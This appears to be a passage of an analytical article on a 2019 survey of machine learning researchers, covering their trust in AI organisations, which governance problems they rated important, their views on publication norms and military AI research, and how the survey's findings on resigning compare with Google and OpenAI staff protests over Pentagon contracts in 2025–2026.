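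Home bias is hard to find elsewhere in the data. Respondents with European degrees gave the EU 1.96, while those with Asian degrees gave it 2.15. Researchers working in industry rated Google at 1.25 and Amazon at 0.63, while academics rated them at 1.40 and 0.92. These gaps are too small to mean much in samples of about 30, but they don't support the idea that working in industry makes people trust it. Workplace also made no significant difference to trust across all the organisations.

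### How much trust is 1.5?

OpenAI's mean score of 1.5, the highest for any company, is the midpoint of the scale, between "not too much" and "a fair amount". That mean could result from respondents splitting evenly between those two answers, or from half having no trust at all and half having a great deal.

The published standard errors help show how much researchers disagreed. Multiplying OpenAI's standard error by the square root of its number of ratings gives a standard deviation, which measures how far answers spread around the mean, of about 0.85. It would be 0.5 if researchers had split evenly between the two middle answers, and 1.5 if they had split evenly between the extremes. Researchers therefore disagreed about OpenAI, and a fair number chose 0 or 3, but they weren't simply divided between those two answers. They agreed more about scientific associations, where the standard deviation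 was about 0.6.

Like the score for HLMI's long-run effects, a mean trust score treats the steps between answers as equal. This matters little for a gap as wide as the one between the EU and Facebook, but it is a reason not to read much into a gap of 0.1 or say that researchers trusted one organisation "twice as much" as another.

The team published only means for researchers' trust, but Zhang and Dafoe published both means and percentages for the public, which allows a rough conversion. Among the public, a mean of 1.05 for the federal government corresponded to 26% of people having at least a fair amount of confidence in it, 1.33 for tech companies to 41%, and 1.56 for the military to 49%. If researchers' answers were spread in a similar way, about half of them trusted OpenAI at least a fair amount, and perhaps a quarter trusted Apple that much.

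In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues described researchers as having "moderate trust in most Western tech companies". That description fits OpenAI, Microsoft, DeepMind and Google. The other three of the seven Western companies scored close to "not too much" or below it, and even the best-rated company scored lower than the UN. The "high" trust in international organisations that they reported was about "a fair amount" on the survey's scale.

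### Trust in bodies with little power

Zhang and colleagues found it notable that the most trusted organisations had a fairly small role in developing and managing AI. This could be an argument for giving them a bigger one. Zhang and Dafoe mentioned that some policy researchers had proposed a politically neutral centre for AI research, modelled on CERN, to reduce the danger of a race between rival states. Machine learning researchers seem to favour the idea.

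The question asked respondents to assume that the organisation had the power to shape AI. Scholars of trust usually distinguish between believing that someone can do a job and believing that they mean well. The team explained in a footnote that it was interested in whether an organisation would act with goodwill and integrity. A respondent could therefore give the UN a 2 while thinking that it would never agree on a policy, or would take ten years to do so. The scores don't show which organisations researchers thought would govern AI well.

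The scores are also hard to compare because some of these bodies have power and others don't. Google and the US military have had many chances to disappoint people. The CERN-like laboratory didn't exist, so respondents could imagine it with CERN's virtues and without the quarrels over money, secrecy and control that a real one would face if AI became as important as they expected. If AAAI, a scientific association, could decide how the world used advanced AI, it would attract lobbying and political pressure that it has never had to deal with. Its high score is good evidence that researchers liked it as it was, but doesn't show how they would feel about it after such a change.

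Scientific associations such as AAAI had another advantage, since they are run by people in the respondents' own profession. The public, with no such connection, rated these associations 1.35, although about one in five people had no opinion on the less familiar organisations.

Researchers trusted the Partnership on AI more than they trusted three of its members. They gave the consortium 1.89, compared with 0.88 for Amazon, 0.58 for Facebook and 0.50 for Baidu. Amazon and Facebook were founding members, and Baidu had joined by the time GovAI published its report on the public survey. Perhaps researchers thought that the consortium's academics and civil society groups would keep the companies in check. Or perhaps many had barely heard of it and relied on the questionnaire's short description, which sounded balanced and public-spirited. The survey had no question about how well respondents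 knew each organisation, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

The EU's score is also ambiguous, because respondents saw only the name. The team meant it to cover EU institutions, universities within the EU, or both, but one respondent may have been rating the European Commission and another a laboratory in Germany or France.

Trust also may not predict what people do. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the differences between companies could matter because companies compete for AI talent. That is plausible, but they didn't test whether respondents would turn down a job at a company they distrusted. In the public survey, Zhang and Dafoe found that Americans who trusted companies, governments or international bodies more were no more likely to support developing AI. Earlier studies of genetically modified food and nanotechnology had found that people who trusted institutions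 more were also more accepting of the technology.

### What has changed since 2019

Several of the organisations have changed since respondents rated them. OpenAI was a non-profit until March 2019, when it announced a "capped-profit" structure that limited what investors could earn. Respondents answered about six months later, and some may still have thought of it as a non-profit. In October 2025 OpenAI made its business a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, controlled by a non-profit foundation. Its score of 1.50 is therefore a poor guide to how much researchers would trust it now.

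Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Researchers had given Google and DeepMind almost identical scores, so the merger probably matters less for interpreting the results. Facebook's parent company became Meta in 2021. The EU's role has become less hypothetical since its AI Act came into force in August 2024, and researchers can now judge the EU by what it does. Some of today's best-known AI companies, including Anthropic (2021), DeepSeek (2023) and xAI (2023), aren't in the survey because they were founded later.

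No survey up to December 2026 appears to have asked AI researchers the same question again. A University College London team surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2024 for *Visions, values, voices* (2025), but aimed to study their values, their hopes for the technology and the role they saw for the public.

The closest thing to a follow-up on trust is a survey of the US public and AI experts by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. Pew's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* describes a widespread lack of confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively and in companies to develop it responsibly. According to eWeek, 55% of the experts and 59% of the public had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. BABL AI's *Americans and AI Experts Split on Artificial Intelligence’s Future, Pew Study Finds* reports that 53% of the experts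 and 62% of the public had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate it.

So experts again differed only slightly from the public on companies, and they had about as little confidence in the government as in the companies. The 2019 results were similar: researchers working in the United States gave the US government 1.11 and the seven Western companies an average of about 1.24. But distrust of companies was strongest among experts at universities, according to *AI experts are optimistic but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025), whereas academics in the 2019 survey trusted companies no less than researchers in industry did. Attitudes may have diverged as the companies grew richer and more powerful, but the two surveys also had different respondents and different questions about companies.

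More recent figures exist only for the public. In a newer Pew survey reported by The Next Web (2026), 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, while the figure for companies was still 59%. The same article cites a March 2025 Pew finding that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI. A Republican was president at the time, so some respondents were probably judging the president. The same could be true of the researchers who rated the US government in 2019, during Donald Trump's first term.

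In a separate survey, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked 2,000 US adults what kinds of organisation they would trust to oversee increasingly powerful AI. Their question is closer to the 2019 one than Pew's is, but like Pew, they surveyed the public rather than researchers.

Pew's question about government is too different from GovAI's to show whether experts' trust has risen or fallen since 2019. Pew asked whether the government will regulate AI effectively, which is mostly about competence, while GovAI assumed competence and asked about intentions. An expert who thinks officials mean well but don't understand AI would rate the government well in GovAI's survey and badly in Pew's.

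## Which problems and uses of AI worried them?

Respondents also rated how important it was for companies and governments to "carefully manage" particular AI problems over the next ten years, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important). 430 people gave 2,150 ratings, between 147 and 179 for each of the 13 problems.

The table shows the mean scores that Zhang and colleagues published, beside those from the 2018 survey of the American public.

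| Problem | Researchers, 2019 | US public, 2018 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in criminal justice | 2.59 | 2.53 | +0.06 |
| Safety of autonomous vehicles | 2.58 | 2.56 | +0.02 |
| Critical system failures | 2.57 | 2.47 | +0.10 |
| Data privacy | 2.55 | 2.62 | −0.07 |
| Surveillance | 2.53 | 2.56 | −0.03 |
| Fake and harmful content online | 2.47 | 2.53 | −0.06 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2.47 | 2.58 | −0.11 |
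| Medical diagnosis | 2.45 | 2.52 | −0.07 |
| Cyber attacks | 2.40 | 2.59 | −0.19 |
| Value alignment | 2.35 | 2.55 | −0.20 |
| Unemployment caused by automation | 2.27 | 2.50 | −0.23 |
| Bias in hiring | 2.18 | 2.54 | −0.36 |
| US-China competition | 1.77 | 2.52 | −0.75 |

Most of the researchers' scores are close to 2.5, halfway between "somewhat important" and "very important". They have a margin of about 0.1 in either direction, so the order of the top few means little. After Holm's correction, only the bottom four problems scored significantly lower than autonomous vehicles. (The caption of the paper's regression table gives critical system failures as the point of comparison, but the numbers show that it was autonomous vehicles.)

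Respondents rated each problem separately, so they could easily give them all high scores, and the gaps between scores are more informative. Bias in hiring and bias in criminal justice are much the same technical problem, since in both an algorithm trained on biased data may treat some groups unfairly. The public gave them almost identical scores, but researchers scored bias in criminal justice 0.41 points higher. Perhaps they thought a wrong decision about prison was much worse than a wrong decision about a job.

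Researchers with a first degree from Europe rated surveillance 2.81 on average, while those with one from China rated it 2.10, although these averages come from only 42 and 27 people. Across all the problems, men's ratings were about 0.28 points lower than those of other respondents, and this difference remained significant after correction.

### Why did competition with China score so low?

Zhang and colleagues thought the low score for US-China competition might come from the wording of the question. Researchers may have believed the risks were real but doubted that tech companies and governments could reduce them by trying to "carefully manage" them. This is plausible, since governments and companies are the ones competing.

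The words "carefully manage" can't explain the gap with the public, because the public's question used them too. The descriptions of the problem are a more likely cause. Researchers read only "Reducing risks from US-China competition over AI". The public's version, reproduced in *Appendix B* of GovAI's full report on the public survey, was about preventing an "arms race". It came with a paragraph on military systems that neither country fully understood and the danger of rapid escalation involving nuclear weapons. Many researchers might have given a higher score after reading that.

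Average ratings of the problem also varied by where respondents earned their first degree: 2.26 for China, 1.90 for the United States and 1.59 for Europe. The difference between the ratings from the China and United States groups wasn't significant, and only 17 people with Chinese degrees rated this problem.

Other comparisons with the public have the same weakness. For critical system failures, researchers read about a regional power cut lasting several days or a trillion-dollar market crash, while the public read about accidents that could kill at least 10% of humanity. On autonomous weapons, researchers rated the importance of treaties to prevent misuse, while the public rated the importance of a ban. The public also read a short explanation of every problem and estimated how likely it was to affect large numbers of people before rating its importance. This may be why the public's 13 scores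 are so close together.

### Value alignment

Value alignment, which the questionnaire described as making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values", scored 2.35 among researchers and 2.55 among the public. The explanation shown to the public included the possibility of AI systems physically harming people, so wording could again explain some of the gap. Background may also matter, since Zhang and Dafoe found in the public survey that people with degrees in computer science or engineering considered the problems less important than other people did.

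The score of 2.35 is consistent with 68% of respondents wanting more priority for AI safety research, because a problem can be somewhat less important than data privacy and still deserve more research than it gets. Researchers also had to think about the next ten years, and as a group they gave HLMI only about a 5% chance of existing by 2030. Someone who associated alignment with very advanced AI could have considered it a serious problem for later.

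The American public rated value alignment as more important than critical system failures, even though the description of the failures mentioned the deaths of a tenth of humanity. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that respondents had weighted each problem's harm by its probability, and recommended interpreting the importance scores accordingly. A low score may therefore mean that people thought a problem was unlikely, rather than that they thought it would do little harm.

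### Should researchers check their work before publishing it?

The survey took place during an argument about openness. In February 2019, OpenAI had announced GPT-2 but released only a small version because it feared malicious use. It released the full model in November.

The team asked whether research institutions, including companies, governments and universities, should practise *pre-publication review*. By this it meant a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publishing any work that has some chance of causing harm. The discussion had to meet three conditions:

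- It includes the lead and senior authors.
- It lasts at least an hour.
- It can lead to real decisions, such as leaving out part of the research.

Respondents also had to consider the burden of the proposal, such as the researchers' time. Of the 373 who saw the question, 20% strongly agreed and 39% somewhat agreed, giving the published figure of 59%. Another 19% somewhat disagreed and 14% strongly disagreed, or 33% in total. (Adding the unrounded figures gives 60% and 34%.) The scale had no neutral option, so people without a firm view had to lean one way or choose "don't know", as 6% did. Most of the support was mild, but the proposal was also fairly demanding, since an hour of the senior author's time is a real burden in a field where people submit several papers a year.

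Support was stronger among people who knew more about AI safety research and among those who wanted it prioritized more. Both links were significant after correction.

Respondents also used a six-point scale to say which parts of a research project researchers should share publicly. A 5 meant "it must be shared every time", a 4 meant researchers need a very strong reason not to share, and a 3 meant they are encouraged to share.

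| Part of the research | Mean score (0 to 5) |
|---|---|
| High-level description of methods | 4.81 |
| Results | 4.63 |
| Detailed description of methods | 4.52 |
| Algorithms | 4.30 |
| Code | 3.74 |
| Training data | 3.54 |
| Trained model | 3.46 |

While 84% thought that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% thought the same of the trained model. The average answer still favored sharing models, falling between "encouraged" and sharing unless there was a "very strong reason not to". Respondents educated in Asia were more in favor of sharing models (4.04) than those educated in North America (3.16).

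This pattern makes it hard to check other people's work, because researchers can read about a method but often can't reproduce the result without the code, data or model.

The biggest American AI companies now share much less than these researchers wanted. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sold access to their strongest models without releasing the models themselves, which many respondents could have accepted. But respondents also thought that researchers should nearly always describe their methods in detail, and the reports that came with the models typically contained many test results and little about the models' size, design or training data.

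Other releases were more open. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 and a paper describing its training, but kept the training data private. That August, OpenAI released two smaller models, its first openly available language models since GPT-2.

The secrecy doesn't show that companies have adopted pre-publication review. When OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4 in 2023, it cited competition as well as safety. A company can keep its methods secret to protect its profits without discussing the ethics, and outsiders usually can't tell whether it discussed them.

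### Weapons, surveillance and logistics

The team asked respondents whether they supported or opposed researchers in their own country working on three kinds of AI. One was lethal autonomous weapons for the military, which can target and fire on their own once a person has activated them. Another was surveillance technology to help intelligence agencies analyse images, video, sound and text. The third was logistics algorithms to help the military store, buy and transport supplies.

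| Response | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly oppose | 58% | 20% | 6% |
| Somewhat oppose | 16% | 21% | 8% |
| Neither | 14% | 26% | 36% |
| Somewhat support | 7% | 22% | 24% |
| Strongly support | 1% | 7% | 20% |
| Don't know or no answer | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| People asked | 306 | 289 | 281 |

More of these researchers supported military logistics research than opposed it, even though the supplies in the question included weapons. Many seem to have judged military work by how directly it would contribute to killing. Zhang and colleagues noted that an earlier survey of AI professionals in the United States had also found more opposition to battlefield uses than to other uses.

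Respondents were split on surveillance research, and their views again differed by where they had studied. Those with a first degree from China leaned slightly towards supporting it, while those with European or American degrees leaned against it. Every group the team compared opposed weapons research on average, but respondents with Chinese degrees opposed it less strongly than those with European degrees.

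Researchers' opposition to weapons research stood out much more than the importance score they gave autonomous weapons, which was in the middle of the list at 2.47. The two questions measure different things, since a researcher might refuse to build such weapons but doubt that a treaty would stop anyone else, or think that self-driving cars are more pressing for the next ten years.

### Project Maven

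The best-known recent case of AI workers resisting a military contract was Project Maven, which Google gave up after more than 3,000 employees signed a petition. The project used computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, to analyse drone footage. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this analysis was part of choosing targets. Several employees also resigned, and Google afterwards published principles that ruled out developing AI for weapons.

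The GovAI team briefly described the dispute and asked whether respondents supported Google's decision to withdraw. Of the 453 people who saw the question, 59% supported the decision (38% strongly and 21% somewhat), 23% were neutral, and 9% opposed it. Respondents who were more opposed to work on autonomous weapons tended to support the withdrawal more, with each additional point of opposition on a five-point scale associated with nearly half a point more support on another five-point scale.

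Maven analysed video, though, so it was closer to the surveillance technology that only 41% opposed than to an autonomous weapon. Its link with targeting may explain why more people objected to it. The question may also have encouraged support for the company's decision, because it included the employees' ethical concerns but no argument for the contract. And it's easier to approve of a decision already made than to demand a new one.

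### Who said they would resign?

People who opposed a kind of research then had to imagine that their own organisation had decided to do it. They could choose any number of actions from a list. The results depend on whether one counts only these opponents or everyone asked about that kind of research.

| Action | Opponents of autonomous weapons research (225) | Everyone asked about autonomous weapons (306) | Everyone asked about surveillance (289) | Everyone asked about logistics (281) |
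|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid working on the project | 75% | 55% | 29% | 10% |
| Raise concerns with a superior | 69% | 51% | 29% | 9% |
| Sign a petition | 61% | 45% | 25% | 7% |
| Resign or threaten to resign | 42% | 31% | 11% | 2% |
| Join a public protest | 40% | 29% | 13% | 3% |
| Speak out publicly | 34% | 25% | 14% | 3% |
| Speak out anonymously | 34% | 25% | 13% | 4% |

Among opponents of autonomous weapons research, 42% said they would resign or threaten to, and fewer than 1% said they would do nothing. Those who would resign or threaten to made up 31% of everyone asked about the research, which is the better estimate for researchers as a group. It assumes that nobody who wasn't opposed would resign, which seems fair.

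Neither figure shows how many would resign, because the questionnaire combined resigning with threatening to resign, which is much less risky. Most respondents worked in academia, so many of them worked for employers that were unlikely to start building weapons. They may never have thought about how they would pay the rent, or what would happen to their visas, if they resigned.

Research in other areas suggests that intentions predict behavior, but imperfectly. In 2006, the psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined the results of 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. A medium-to-large change in intentions led to a small-to-medium change in behavior. The gap between intention and behavior is probably wider for resigning than for signing a petition, because resigning is a bigger sacrifice and hard to reverse. Some people may even do more than they expected, because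 signing is easier when a colleague has already written the letter.

### What did staff do in 2025 and 2026?

In February 2025, Google removed from its public principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. A year later, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, because it wanted to rule out domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

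Anthropic was not refusing military work in general. Government records that The Intercept sued to obtain show close ties between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (Biddle 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

Employees of Anthropic's rivals supported its two limits in an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged Google and OpenAI to refuse the same demands. The letter had more than 200 signatures by 27 February 2026, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. The total was close to 900 by 10 March, when Fortune (2026) reported that employees of rival companies had also backed Anthropic in a court filing. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI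 employees sign open letter urging limits* reported nearly a thousand.

The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI employees had also written to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to ask for similar limits. HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* describes letters from workers at other companies the campaign reached, including Amazon and Microsoft.

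OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours after Anthropic's talks had collapsed. Nearly 100 OpenAI employees signed the letter, according to Hvylya, a news site summarising a report in The Atlantic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led the company's hardware and robotics work, left over the controversy. Some customers boycotted ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

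In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Nearly 600 employees signed a protest letter when news of the likely deal leaked. One Google DeepMind researcher told Fortune that the total had since reached about a thousand, and another, Alex Turner, publicly called the agreement "shameful". Google kept the contract and told its staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. On 1 May, the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

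*Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) reported in June that a director had left Google over its military contracts. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that she resigned in October. The BBC spoke to several others at Google DeepMind who had recently resigned or were preparing to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

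Petition signatures at Google outnumbered known resignations by perhaps a hundred to one. In the 2019 survey, 45% of those asked about autonomous weapons said they would sign a petition and 31% said they would resign or threaten to, a ratio of only about three to two. This suggests that the survey's resignation figure is a poor guide to how many people leave.

The protest was also smaller than the one over Maven, although Google had grown. Its parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees in early 2018 and more than 180,000 by 2025, so about one employee in 30 supported the Maven petition and fewer than one in 150 supported the 2026 letter. Employees may have objected less strongly, but Nolan reported other possible reasons. Job cuts had made workers easier to replace, and Google had shut down its internal social network and many of the internal mailing lists that employees could have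 used to organise. Some employees didn't know about the deal because Google hadn't clearly announced it to them.

### Why these cases don't settle the question

The survey question was about an organisation that had decided to research lethal autonomous weapons. None of these companies announced such a decision. They gave the Pentagon access to general-purpose models. Google's agreement includes a statement that its AI should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Fortune that the Pentagon has no enforceable obligation to respect this. An employee could still reasonably see the contract as closer to surveillance or logistics, for which far fewer respondents said they would resign.

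Unlike the researchers surveyed, most of Google's employees don't publish at machine learning conferences. The people who oppose military work most strongly may also have avoided these companies or left years earlier. Anthropic's staff had less reason to protest, because their employer had refused the terms they might have objected to.

Even those who left had more than one reason. Liguori objected to Google's work for the Israeli military and to the Pentagon contract, and had come to doubt that the company's technology would benefit society at all.

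The public record also leaves out the actions that respondents chose most often. Researchers rarely appear in the news when they quietly move to another project, complain to a manager, or threaten to resign and then stay. The number of known resignations is a minimum, since people can leave without giving their reasons.

A better test would follow the same people. Only the GovAI team knows who said in 2019 that they would resign, and it could look up which of them later worked for a company that took on military contracts and how they responded.
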